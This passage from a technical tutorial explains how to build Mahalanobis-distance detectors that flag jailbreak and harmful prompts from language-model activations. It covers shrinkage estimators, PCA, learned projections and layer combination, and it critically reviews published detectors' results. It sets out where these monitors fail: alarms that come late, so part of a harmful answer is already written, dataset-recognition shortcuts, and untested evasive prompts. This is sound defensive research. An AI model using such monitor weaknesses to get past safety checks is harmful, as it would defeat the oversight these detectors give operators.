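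### Setting the strength from the data

Ledoit and Wolf chose $a$ to minimise the expected squared error of the whole matrix, summed over its entries. $S$ is right on average but noisy, and the equal-variance matrix is stable but biased. The best weight on the second matrix is the sampling error of $S$ divided by the total squared distance between the two. Their estimate of this ratio is

$$a = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert z_i z_i^\top - S\rVert_F^2}{\lVert S-\bar v I\rVert_F^2}\right\},\qquad z_i = x_i-\bar x,$$

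where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries and $S$ uses the divisor $n$. The numerator measures how much the contributions of single prompts disagree. The formula doesn't require Gaussian data, and it needs neither a validation set nor harmful prompts. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) describes a detector for models that read both images and text, and *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* applies Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage wherever a source of prompts has few samples.

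Oracle-approximating shrinkage (OAS) uses the same target matrix but assumes that the data are Gaussian. Under that assumption the sampling error follows from two traces, which makes the estimate steadier when prompts are scarce. The formula becomes easier to read with the ratio

$$k = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,S)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(S^2)},$$

which roughly counts the directions that carry the variance. It equals $D$ if all variances are equal and 1 if a single direction carries everything. The OAS strength is

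$$a = \min\left\{1,\;\frac{1-2/D+k}{(n+1-2/D)\,(1-k/D)}\right\}.$$

Suppose $k=20$, meaning that most of the variance lies in a few dozen of the 4,096 directions. OAS then gives $a=0.105$ for 200 prompts and $a=0.0105$ for 2,000. These are close to the two shrinkage strengths in the three-axis example, which gave the unseen axis weights that differed by a factor of ten.

OAS and Ledoit–Wolf give such small shrinkage strengths because they minimise the error in the covariance matrix, which depends mostly on the largest variances. The Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of that matrix, which depends mostly on the smallest variances, so the strength that minimises the covariance error can be far too weak for computing the distance.

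### The Kubokawa–Srivastava estimator

Kubokawa and Srivastava (2008), in *Estimation of the precision matrix of a singular Wishart distribution*, worked on the inverse directly. They looked for estimators that improve on the pseudo-inverse when the dimension exceeds the number of degrees of freedom. The Bayes ridge-type estimator, in the form that detectors commonly use, is

$$\hat\Sigma^{-1} = D\,\bigl[(n-1)\,S + \mathrm{tr}(S)\,I\bigr]^{-1}.$$

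Substituting $\mathrm{tr}(S)=D\bar v$ and taking out the factor $n-1+D$ turns this into

$$\hat\Sigma^{-1} = a\,\bigl[(1-a)\,S + a\,\bar v\,I\bigr]^{-1},\qquad a = \frac{D}{D+n-1}.$$

This is the inverse of the Ledoit–Wolf mixture times a constant, and the constant doesn't affect the ranking of prompts. The strength depends only on the number of prompts and the number of dimensions, so there is nothing to tune. For 4,096 dimensions it is far larger than the strength from OAS:

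| Reference prompts | OAS strength if $k=20$ | Kubokawa–Srivastava strength |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.105 | 0.954 |
| 2,000 | 0.0105 | 0.672 |
| 20,000 | 0.0011 | 0.170 |

With 200 prompts, the Kubokawa–Srivastava formula gives a detector close to plain Euclidean distance, except that it gives less weight to the most variable directions. The OAS detector is very sensitive to any offset in the 3,897 directions where the sample variance is zero.

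The theory doesn't establish which of these is better for a detector. Kubokawa and Inoue measured the error of an estimated inverse by how far its product with the true covariance is from the identity matrix. In their approximation for when dimensions far outnumber prompts, the estimator above has lower error than the pseudo-inverse if $D\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2) < 2(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2$. This is equivalent to $k > D/2$, with $k$ computed from the true covariance, so $k$ must exceed 2,048 in 4,096 dimensions. Activations whose variance is concentrated in a few dozen directions don't meet this condition.

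Kubokawa and Inoue's simulations, with 80 dimensions, were more favourable to the ridge-type inverse. With 60 or 40 samples from distributions whose covariance matrices had mild or moderate correlations, a large ridge constant reduced the error by 94% to nearly 100% compared with the pseudo-inverse. A much smaller constant did far worse than the pseudo-inverse. With 120 or 200 samples, where an ordinary inverse exists, the large constant increased the error by 24% to 38%. Their matrices had fairly even variances, though, and the error in the inverse is only an indirect measure of detection, which depends on the directions in which harmful prompts differ.

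Two methods for classifying images from a few examples show the practical choice. Both use features from CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in one space. *A Hard-to-Beat Baseline for Training-free CLIP-based Adaptation* (2024) adopts the Kubokawa–Srivastava estimator to avoid extra computation. *LE-GDA* (2026) multiplies the average variance by a ridge coefficient and picks the coefficient on validation data, separately for each set of features it uses. Tuning makes sense when the validation data include examples of the harm to detect. An operator who has only benign prompts can instead choose the $a$ that gives held-out benign prompts the highest average log-density,

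$$-\tfrac12\bigl(\log|\hat\Sigma_a| + d_a(x)^2\bigr),$$

up to a constant. The determinant term matters here. Without it, the criterion would always favour inflating the variances, since that makes every distance smaller.

### Diagonal and pooled covariances

A diagonal covariance keeps the $D$ variances on the diagonal of $S$ and sets all correlations to zero. The squared distance is then

$$d(x)^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac{(x_j-\bar x_j)^2}{s_j^2},$$

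where $s_j^2$ is the sample variance of coordinate $j$. Two hundred prompts estimate each variance with a relative error of about 10%, there is no matrix to invert, and there is no strength to choose. The assumption is that coordinates vary independently. In the earlier example with correlation 0.8, the points $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ would therefore get the same score. A compromise, $(1-a)S + a\,\mathrm{diag}(S)$, weakens the correlations and leaves the variances alone. Kubokawa and Inoue also studied a ridge with this diagonal form, and in their analysis its advantage holds when the true covariance is nearly diagonal.

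Pooling helps when the reference set has several classes, such as benign and harmful prompts or clusters of benign ones. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, a study of unfamiliar images, write the pooled covariance as

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac1N\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{i\in c}(x_i-\hat\mu_c)(x_i-\hat\mu_c)^\top,$$

with $N$ prompts in $C$ classes. This loses only one degree of freedom per class. Suppose that there are 5,000 benign and 5,000 harmful prompts. A separate covariance for each class has an inverse inflated 5.5 times, while the inverse of the pooled one, with 9,998 degrees of freedom, is inflated 1.7 times.

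Using a pooled covariance matrix assumes that all classes spread in the same way around their means. Harmful prompts from a single jailbreak template probably violate this assumption, since they share most of their text and should form a tighter cluster than ordinary benign prompts. If the harmful class is also small, the pooled matrix mostly describes benign prompts, so the detector scales the distance to the harmful mean by the spread of benign prompts.

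Regularised discriminant analysis covers the cases between separate and pooled matrices. As Price, Geyer and Rothman (2013), in *Ridge Fusion in Statistical Learning*, describe it, Friedman's 1989 method inverts a linear combination of the class covariance, the pooled covariance and the identity matrix. One way to write it is

$$\hat\Sigma_c = (1-a-b)\,S_c + b\,S_{\text{pooled}} + a\,\bar v\,I.$$

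The two strengths $a$ and $b$ must be tuned on held-out data, which is feasible with 5,000 prompts of each class. With 100 harmful prompts, $S_c$ is so noisy that it is safer to start with $a+b=1$, which gives $S_c$ no weight.

### When activations aren't Gaussian

Shrinkage deals with having too few prompts. Other problems remain however many prompts there are.

Transformer activations often have a few coordinates that are far larger than the rest. Suppose one coordinate has variance 1,000,000 and the other 4,095 have variances around 1, so the average variance is 245. With $a=0.1$, shrinkage multiplies each variance by 0.9 and adds 24.5. A variance of 1 becomes 25.4 and a variance of 0.01 becomes 24.5, so the weights of those two coordinates, which differed by a factor of 100, now differ by about 4%. A single large coordinate thus makes the detector close to Euclidean distance on all the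 others. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before the fit avoids this, and is equivalent to shrinking towards $\mathrm{diag}(S)$.

Heavy tails cause a different problem. In a Gaussian with 4,096 dimensions, squared distances stay within a few hundred of their mean. Suppose each benign prompt's offset from the mean is multiplied by a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. The squared distances then have a standard deviation of about 820, and the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate rises from about 4,300 to about 6,200. If harmful prompts have a shift that adds 400 to the squared distance, the detector would flag about 3% of them, compared with 97% in the Gaussian case. More reference prompts wouldn't help, because the covariance in this example is already exact.

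One cause of such variation is the length of the activation vector. In Gemma 3, an open model from Google, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found last-token activations with an average length of about 62,000. The lengths differed widely between prompts, but the directions were similar, with cosines between 0.95 and 0.99. Euclidean distance between such activations mostly measures the difference in length. In that paper, its correlation with the harmful behaviour studied had the opposite sign to that of an angle-based distance. The effect appeared to be specific to Gemma 3, so an engineer should check how much the lengths vary in their own model.

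Length normalisation removes differences in length between activations by replacing each activation $x$ with $x/\lVert x\rVert$ before estimating the mean and covariance. For example, $(3,4)$ and $(30,40)$ both become $(0.6, 0.8)$. Müller and Hein proposed this step for image classifiers in a 2025 method called Mahalanobis++. According to Kim and Yoon, who build their own detector on it, the normalised features fit the Gaussian assumption better.

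Normalisation removes an activation's length, which loses useful information when length distinguishes harmful prompts. It can also cause problems when one coordinate accounts for most of the length, because normalising then amounts to dividing every other coordinate by that one. Standardising the coordinates first avoids this. The evidence for normalisation comes from image classifiers, so for prompts it is best to fit the detector with and without it and compare the results on held-out data.

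### Does the covariance earn its place?

Full shrinkage gives plain distance, so a fair test of the covariance is to compare the detector with and without it. Chrabąszcz and colleagues ran this comparison on four instruction-tuned models. Their detector computes one mean for safe prompts and one for harmful prompts and labels a new prompt by comparing its distances to the two. The Mahalanobis version uses a shared covariance and the Kubokawa–Srivastava inverse. They trained on WildGuardMix, a collection of safe and harmful prompts that includes jailbreaks, and averaged the F1 score over eight test sets. With activations from the last layer only, the results were:

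| Model | F1, plain distance | F1, Mahalanobis distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.17 | 86.25 | 9.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.39 | 84.18 | 6.79 |
| OLMo2 7B | 83.61 | 89.44 | 5.83 |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.97 | 85.36 | 10.39 |

As a baseline for these scores, a detector that flags every prompt would average an F1 of 70.8, given the numbers of safe and harmful prompts in the eight test sets. It would score 100 on HarmBench and Simple Safety Tests, which contain no safe prompts, and 95.0 on WildJailbreak, where 2,000 of 2,210 prompts are harmful. A detector can therefore raise its F1 on these three sets by flagging more prompts. With Llama, the Mahalanobis version raised the F1 on HarmBench from 80.50 to 99.16 by catching 98% of the harmful prompts instead of 67%, but any accompanying increase in false alarms can't be measured on HarmBench.

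ToxicChat is a stricter test, since it has 2,491 safe prompts and 362 harmful ones, and flagging everything would score only 22.5. The Mahalanobis distance raised the F1 from 50.59 to 64.82 on Llama, from 44.62 to 56.91 on Mistral and from 58.68 to 74.59 on OLMo2. It made almost no difference on Qwen3 (67.61 and 67.47). On OpenAI's moderation set, which is also mostly safe, the plain distance scored 0.64 points higher on Mistral and 0.97 higher on OLMo2. The covariance helped on most sets, including some where extra alarms lower the score. The experiment compares full shrinkage with only one formula for the shrinkage strength, and a different strength might have done better than both.

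A covariance estimated from far fewer prompts than dimensions can also be useful. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* reports a one-class test on LLaVA, a model that reads images and text. The detector used length-normalised or otherwise scaled activations from a middle layer and a regularised covariance estimated from only 414 benign samples. Its AUROC was 0.994 against jailbreaks from three collections. A score based on the distance to the three nearest reference samples reached 0.964 on the same activations.

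This test was easy, however, because the benign test samples came from the same benchmark as the 414 reference samples, while the attacks came from elsewhere. A detector could do well by recognising the benchmark. The paper presents the result as a sign that the evaluation protocol is weak.

### How many prompts are enough

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained their full detector, which combines several layers, on random subsets of WildGuardMix. The F1 scores were:

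| Model | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.68 | 86.18 | 87.75 | 88.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 79.57 | 85.05 | 87.01 | 87.34 |
| OLMo2 7B | 85.65 | 87.07 | 87.82 | 90.18 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.24 | 83.96 | 86.12 | 86.63 |

The table's caption describes these numbers as averages over all the harmfulness test sets, but the paper's main text describes them as F1 scores on WildGuardMix alone. The main text is almost certainly right about the two rival detectors, and probably about most of the table. Each rival has a full-training-set score on each of the four models, and all eight scores match the WildGuardMix column of the paper's detailed results to two decimal places. None matches the corresponding average over the eight test sets.

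The exception is OLMo2's score of 90.18, which equals the model's average over the eight test sets. Its WildGuardMix score elsewhere in the paper is 88.52. The jump from 87.82 to 90.18 in the last column therefore probably comes from confusing the two measures, and the real gain from the last increase in data is closer to 0.7 points.

On this reading, increasing the number of prompts from 100 to 1,000 raised the F1 by 1.4 to 5.5 points, and a further increase to 10,000 raised it by 0.8 to 2.2. Competing single-layer detectors sometimes did better with little data. With 100 prompts on Qwen3, one of them scored 80.42, compared with 79.24 for the Mahalanobis detector.

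The strength formula helps explain why 100 prompts can work in 4,096 dimensions. With the standard form of the Kubokawa–Srivastava estimator, $a$ is 0.98 for 100 prompts, 0.80 for 1,000 and 0.29 for 10,000. With 100 prompts, the detector does little more than compare plain distances to two means, which needs little data. It uses more of the covariance as the number of prompts grows. The table doesn't isolate the effect of this change, because the means and layer weights also improve with more data.

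The results also apply only to a detector with a mean for each class. A one-class detector adds up the estimation errors of all 4,096 directions, so it probably needs more prompts for a stable ranking.

### What the detector has to store

The storage needed depends on the score and the estimator. For a one-class detector, the full inverse takes about 67 megabytes per layer, as calculated earlier. When there are fewer prompts than dimensions, a smaller representation gives exactly the same distances. A shrunk covariance from 200 prompts has only 199 directions with their own variances, and all others share the variance $a\bar v$. Storing those 199 directions takes 199 × 4,096 numbers, or about 3.3 megabytes at four bytes each. A diagonal covariance needs only a mean and 4,096 variances, about 33 kilobytes.

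A detector with two means and a shared covariance is cheaper still. Subtracting the squared distance to the harmful mean $\mu_h$ from the squared distance to the benign mean $\mu_b$ cancels the term that is quadratic in $x$:

$$d_b(x)^2 - d_h(x)^2 = 2(\mu_h-\mu_b)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}x + \mu_b^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\mu_b - \mu_h^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\mu_h.$$

The engineer computes the vector $2\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_h-\mu_b)$ and the constant once, then discards the covariance. *LE-GDA* stores its classifier this way. At four bytes per number, the detector takes about 16 kilobytes per layer, and each score requires one dot product.

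Chrabąszcz and colleagues report that their method stores about 24 kilobytes per layer in half precision, or 768 kilobytes for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 16 gigabytes for a typical guard model. The formula in their appendix squares the dimension, which would give about 100 megabytes per layer. The square looks like a misprint, because three vectors of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each take up about 24 kilobytes.

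### Choosing an estimator

1. Compare the number of reference prompts with the number of dimensions. Below about ten times as many prompts as dimensions, the plain inverse is inflated by more than 11%, so use shrinkage. Never use the pseudo-inverse for a one-class score.
2. Look at the variance of each coordinate and the spread of activation lengths. If a few coordinates dominate, standardise all of them. If lengths vary widely, fit a second version on length-normalised activations.
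3. With several classes, start from the pooled covariance. Move towards separate matrices only if each class has several thousand prompts and held-out results improve.
4. Compute the strength from both OAS and the Kubokawa–Srivastava formula. They can differ by a factor of ten or more, so try both values and several between them, along with the diagonal covariance and $a=1$.
5. If harmful prompts are available, compare the candidates by detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate on held-out prompts. If not, compare them by the average log-density of held-out benign prompts.
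6. Check the average squared distance of held-out benign prompts against that of the reference prompts. A ratio far above 1 means that the estimate follows the reference prompts too closely, and that more shrinkage, more prompts or a projection to fewer dimensions would help.
7. If $a=1$ does as well as anything else, drop the covariance and store only the means.

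## Scoring in fewer dimensions and across layers

Shrinkage stabilises a covariance matrix that is too large for the data. The alternative is to make the matrix smaller by projecting each activation to a shorter vector before fitting the Gaussians. In 64 dimensions, a covariance matrix has 2,080 distinct entries instead of 8.4 million, and with 2,000 reference prompts its inverse is only about 3% too large without shrinkage. But the detector can't use any information the projection removes.

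### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the reference activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. The engineer keeps the first $R$ directions, computes each prompt's offsets $l_1,\dots,l_R$ from the mean along them, and fits a Gaussian to those $R$ numbers. If the same benign prompts supply the directions and the Gaussian, the offsets are uncorrelated, and the squared distance is the start of the sum over all 4,096 directions:

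$$d_R(x)^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{R}\frac{l_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

Summing over fewer directions adds less noise to the distance. In the earlier example, harmful prompts differed from benign ones by three standard deviations in one direction, and the full distance caught 1.3% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate. If PCA keeps 64 directions including that one, the distance catches about 6.5%, and if it keeps 10, about 26%. If PCA drops that direction, the distance flags 1% of harmful prompts, the same as for benign prompts.

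PCA can easily drop a direction that separates harmful prompts from benign ones, because it ranks directions only by how much benign prompts vary along them. It removes the low-variance directions first, and these are the ones that the Mahalanobis distance magnifies. In the two-dimensional example with benign variances of 9 and 1, reducing to one component keeps only the first coordinate. The distance of the harmful prompt at $(0,3)$ then falls from 3 to 0, the same as that of a prompt at the benign mean.

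Including harmful prompts in the PCA helps only if they lie far enough from the harmless ones. With equal numbers of both classes, a separation of $\delta$ between the class means along a direction adds $\delta^2/4$ to the variance in that direction. Harmful prompts centred on $(0,3)$ raise the second coordinate's variance from 1 to 3.25, still well below the first coordinate's 9, so PCA drops the second coordinate again. PCA would keep it only for separations above about 5.7.

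Another remedy is to keep the length of the discarded part as an extra score:

$$q^2 = \lVert x-\mu\rVert^2 - \sum_{j=1}^{R} l_j^2.$$

This is the $q$ that appeared when a shrunk covariance split the distance into two parts. It can show that a prompt is unusual outside the $R$ directions, but not in which direction.

PCA works well when harmful and benign prompts differ along high-variance directions, as the two sets of photographs did in the test by Ren and colleagues. Results for prompts are mixed. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* compared several projections, each followed by the same Mahalanobis detector, which fits Gaussians to both benign and malicious prompts. On LLaVA, the AUROC was 0.950 with all 4,096 coordinates and between 0.949 and 0.962 with 32 to 256 principal components. On InternVL3 8B, another vision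 language model, it was 0.810 without a projection and between 0.832 and 0.885 with PCA. The best number of components was 256 on LLaVA and 128 on InternVL3.

The unprojected detector on InternVL3 had an accuracy of 50.6% and an F1 of 66.9, almost exactly what it would get by flagging every prompt in a balanced test set. The detector's scores still ranked prompts moderately well, but the threshold chosen on the training data didn't work on the test data.

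### Tracking the answer as the model writes it

In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined PCA with a Gaussian for each class and applied them to the model's answer as well as the prompt. They reasoned that a jailbreak disguises the request but the answer has to spell out the harmful content. In their measurements, the average jailbreak prompt looked benign at its last token, and the activations then drifted towards the malicious Gaussian as the model answered. The drift was almost immediate on Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, but took more than 37 tokens on Llama 2 7B.

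The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect activations at eight layers for 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions.
2. Project the activations to 64 principal components. At each layer, fit one Gaussian to each class, with a constant added to the variances for stability.
3. While the model writes, average the activations of the last three tokens, project the result, and compute the distance to the benign mean minus the distance to the malicious mean.
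4. Smooth this difference over a window of eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and average it over the eight layers to get $\bar r_t$. Then update a running score, $p_t = 0.8\,p_{t-1} + 0.2\,\bar r_t$, which starts at zero.
5. If the running score reaches the threshold at three tokens in a row, pause and ask a language model whether the partial answer is safe. By default this judge is the protected model itself. If it answers "safe", reset the score to zero and continue.

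The smoothing delays the alarm. Suppose $\bar r_t$ is 10 from the first token and the threshold is 6. The running score is 5.9 after four tokens and 6.7 after five, so the alarm comes at the seventh. In the tests, the system typically stopped an attack after 18 to 33 tokens, but it needed about 86 for DeepInception, which hides the request in nested fictional scenes. A user watching the answer appear would see everything written before the system stopped it.

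Liu and colleagues tested 12 kinds of jailbreak and counted how often the model gave a harmful answer. With the defence, the average rate fell from 52% to 2% on Llama 2 7B, from 57% to 4% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 75% to 10% on Mistral 7B and from 75% to 5% on Vicuna 7B. On the larger Qwen3 32B, the average with the defence was 5%. (The text gives 0.05%, apparently because the fraction 0.05 was mistaken for a percentage.) The headline defence rate of 95% includes requests that the model refused on its own, so it is not a detection rate. Llama 2 resisted 48% of the attacks without the defence.

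These results also depend on the whole system, including the judge, which prevents many of the false alarms. On Vicuna, the full system raised the false-alarm rate on benign test prompts by 1.0 percentage point over the undefended model, while the version without the judge raised it by 18.4 points. Removing the Gaussians and calling the judge every 40 tokens also raised it by 1.0 point, but added 750 milliseconds per answer instead of the full system's 190. The ablation therefore shows that the Gaussian stage saves time. Liu and colleagues don't report attack success for either reduced version, so it's unclear whether the Gaussian stage catches attacks that regular calls to the judge would miss.

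It is also unclear how much PCA contributes, because Liu and colleagues report no comparison with unprojected activations. They do not say whether they computed the components from benign prompts, malicious prompts or both, which matters for the reasons above.

Their rule for choosing layers looks questionable. At each layer, they draw a boundary around 90% of the malicious activations, then move jailbreak activations in random directions and record how far each must move to get outside it. They keep the eight layers with the smallest median distance. But a jailbreak activation that is already outside the boundary has a distance of zero, so a layer where most jailbreaks start outside would rank among the best. The distances are also in raw units, which favours layers with small activations. Comparing detection rates on held-out prompts would be a simpler way to choose.

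### A projection trained on labelled prompts

Instead of keeping the directions of greatest variance, an engineer can train the projection to separate harmful prompts from benign ones. Mahalanobis Contrastive Detection, a method from *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, does this with a three-layer neural network that maps an activation from a middle layer to 256 numbers. The training minimises a weighted sum of two terms. One pulls prompts from the same dataset together and pushes different datasets apart. The other pushes the benign and malicious centres apart until they are at least $m_s$ from each other:

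$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = \max\bigl(0,\; m_s - \lVert\mu_{\text{benign}}-\mu_{\text{malicious}}\rVert\bigr).$$

Both terms matter. On LLaVA the AUROC was 0.988 with both, 0.924 without the dataset term and 0.906 without the separation term.

After training, the method fits one Gaussian to each dataset in the 256-dimensional space. The training data consist of 1,000 benign prompts from three datasets and 1,000 malicious ones from three others. The score is the smallest distance to a benign dataset minus the smallest distance to a malicious one:

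$$s(x) = \min_{k\,\in\,\text{benign}} d_k(x) \;-\; \min_{k\,\in\,\text{malicious}} d_k(x).$$

If a prompt is at distances 18, 22 and 25 from the benign datasets and 15, 20 and 30 from the malicious ones, it scores $18-15=3$ and looks harmful. A prompt at distance 60 from its nearest benign dataset and 59 from its nearest malicious one scores only 1, though a one-class detector would flag it. The difference score avoids false alarms on unfamiliar harmless prompts, but it also misses new attacks that resemble nothing in the training data.

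Even after projection to 256 dimensions, the method needs Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage for two of the six datasets because they contribute fewer prompts (150 and 218) than there are dimensions. The score omits the log-determinant term, which matters when each dataset has its own covariance.

The learned projection beat PCA on both models in the comparison above, with AUROCs of 0.986 on LLaVA and 0.950 on InternVL3. At the best layers and the thresholds chosen on training data, the detector performed as follows:

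| Model | Layer | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 16 | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 22 | 0.981 | 98.2% | 24.2% |
| InternVL3 8B | 21 | 0.962 | 95.2% | 17.0% |

These are averages over 20 training runs with different random seeds. On LLaVA, the standard deviation between runs was only 0.001 for AUROC but 5.2 percentage points for the false-alarm rate, which was 2.8% in the best run. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* attributes the instability to training a projection with about a million parameters on only 2,000 prompts. An operator who trains the projection once could get a much better or worse detector than the average.

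A learned projection also gives up the main advantage of the one-class fit, since it needs labelled attacks. It keeps what distinguishes the six training datasets, so the 256 numbers may lose a direction that matters only for a different kind of attack. The dataset term adds a further risk because every training dataset is either wholly benign or wholly malicious, so the network can lower its loss by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Testing on different datasets, two of which contain both benign and harmful prompts, reduces this problem.

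The procedure can be applied to text-only models because it uses only the activation at the last token, but the results transfer less well. About 60% of the prompts in both training and testing are text only, but the main results pool them with image prompts, so a strong score on images could hide a weaker one on text. The models were also trained further on images, which may have changed how they represent harmful text. I think the advantage over PCA is a good reason to try a learned projection on a text model, but I wouldn't use the AUROC of 0.986 to predict how well it would perform.

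### One angle per prompt

The most drastic reduction keeps a single number. LatentBiopsy, a method that Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, describes, takes the last-token activations of 200 safe prompts from Alpaca and finds their first principal component $c$, a vector of length 1. For each prompt it then computes the angle between the activation and that direction,

$$\theta(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{x\cdot c}{\lVert x\rVert}\right),$$

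and fits a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ to the 200 angles. The alarm score is the negative log-likelihood of the new angle, which ranks prompts exactly as $|\theta-\mu_0|/\sigma_0$ does. This is the Mahalanobis distance in one dimension. The angle doesn't depend on the length of the activation, so the method has length normalisation built in.

Llorente-Saguer tested two small model families, Qwen3.5 0.8B and Qwen2.5 0.5B, each in three versions: the base model, the instruction-tuned model and an "abliterated" model, whose weights have been edited to remove the direction responsible for refusals. The harmful prompts were the 520 in AdvBench, a collection of short harmful instructions, and the benign ones were 520 further Alpaca prompts. The angles are in radians, with standard deviations in brackets.

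| Model | AUROC | Benign angle | Harmful angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, base | 0.964 | 1.16 (0.27) | 1.81 (0.03) |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, instruction-tuned | 0.950 | 1.18 (0.27) | 1.80 (0.03) |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, abliterated | 0.952 | 1.18 (0.27) | 1.80 (0.03) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, base | 0.959 | 1.82 (0.19) | 1.36 (0.03) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, instruction-tuned | 0.942 | 1.76 (0.18) | 1.32 (0.04) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, abliterated | 0.937 | 1.90 (0.25) | 1.30 (0.05) |

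Abliterating the models, which leaves them unable to refuse, changed the AUROC by at most 0.005. This is the most useful result of the experiment because a detector that only measured whether the model was about to refuse should fail on these models. Detection worked slightly better on the base models, which have had no safety training, than on the tuned ones.

Llorente-Saguer also reports that the two families have opposite geometries, because harmful prompts have larger angles than benign ones in Qwen3.5 and smaller angles in Qwen2.5. This difference may be an artifact of the calculation, since the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and reversing $c$ turns every angle $\theta$ into $\pi-\theta$. For the tuned Qwen3.5 model, that would change the benign mean from 1.18 to 1.96 and the harmful mean from 1.80 to 1.34, much like the pattern in Qwen2.5. Reversing $c$ doesn't change the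 alarm score.

The AUROC figures overstate how well the method would work in practice. In all six models, the average harmful prompt lies 2.3 to 2.5 benign standard deviations from the benign mean. If the benign angles are Gaussian, a 1% false-alarm rate requires a threshold of 2.58 standard deviations. This is just beyond where the harmful prompts cluster, so the detector would catch only about 2% to 25% of them, depending on the model. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold falls to 1.96 and the detector would catch nearly all of them. The published results are worse than this Gaussian estimate at the 5% level. Their precision at 90% recall implies that the detector flags 7% to 13% of benign prompts when it catches 90% of harmful ones.

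Llorente-Saguer thinks the harmful cluster is so tight most likely because AdvBench prompts share a narrow sentence pattern, which would give them nearly identical activations at the last token. The detector might then be recognising the pattern rather than the harm. The same doubt applies to the AUROC of 1.000 against 250 safe XSTest prompts that merely sound harmful, since the safe and harmful prompts come from different collections. Testing on XSTest's harmful counterparts to those prompts would be a fairer comparison.

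Llorente-Saguer chose each model's layer by its AUROC on the evaluation prompts, including the harmful ones, which biases the results upwards. The bias is probably modest, because the AUROC differed by less than 0.08 between the best and worst layers. The study also covered only two model families, both from one company, and didn't test prompts written to keep the angle ordinary.

Adding more principal components made the detector worse, lowering the AUROC by between 0.033 and 0.063. In a separate test with two reference directions, keeping only the 10 coordinates with the largest benign variance gave the best results. So the top components contained the signal on these prompts. That is encouraging for PCA, but if the signal is partly sentence pattern, it doesn't show that the top components contain harmful intent.

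### Combining several layers

All these methods still need a layer, or a set of layers, and the best choice differs between models. In Llorente-Saguer's test it was layer 20 of 24 for five models and layer 10 for the sixth. The Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator, the full detector of Chrabąszcz and colleagues, avoids choosing by hand. It repeats the two-mean fit at every layer and converts the two distances at layer $l$ into a probability that the prompt is harmful. With equally common classes, the standard formula is

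$$P^{l}(x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(\tfrac12\bigl[d^{l}_{\text{harm}}(x)^2 - d^{l}_{\text{safe}}(x)^2\bigr]\right)}.$$

(The formula in the paper gives the higher probability to the more distant class, which is presumably a misprint.) The detector then combines the layers as

$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_{l} w^{l}\,P^{l}(x)\Bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Because each $P^l$ lies between 0 and 1, a layer with an extreme distance can't outweigh the others by more than its weight allows.

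Logistic regression on the labelled prompts sets the weights, with a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty makes many weights exactly zero, which suits residual-stream activations because neighbouring layers contain much of the same information. The detector doesn't need to compute scores for layers with zero weight.

The gains over the last layer alone, in F1 averaged over the eight test sets, were:

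| Model | Last layer | Several layers | Gain | Gain with plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.25 | 88.30 | 2.05 | 6.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 84.18 | 87.55 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| OLMo2 7B | 89.44 | 90.18 | 0.74 | 2.13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.36 | 85.95 | 0.59 | 3.99 |

The gains were smaller than those from using the covariance at the last layer. On three of the four models, combining layers also helped less when the detector used the covariance.

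No single layer was best for every model. The weights concentrated on the middle layers in Mistral and on the final layers in OLMo2, which is consistent with the table, where Mistral gained most from using layers other than the last and OLMo2 gained little. This pattern suggests that part of the gain comes from using a better layer rather than from combining several. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that a small subset of layers outperformed both a single layer and all layers together, but the table compares the combination only with the last layer. An operator should also compare the combination with the best single layer, chosen on held-out prompts.

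The layer weights should be fitted on prompts that were not used to fit the Gaussians. Chrabąszcz and colleagues use the same training set for both. With a few hundred prompts and 4,096 dimensions, a layer's distances separate the prompts used to estimate its covariance better than they separate new ones, so the regression may give more weight to the layers that overfit most. Using some of the labelled prompts for the means and covariances and the rest for the weights avoids this, but leaves less data for each.

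## Setting the alarm threshold

The operator has to choose the score above which the detector flags a prompt as suspicious. Gaussian theory gives a threshold for a one-class detector, but it fails on language model activations. The operator therefore has to set the threshold from the scores of real benign prompts.

### The textbook threshold

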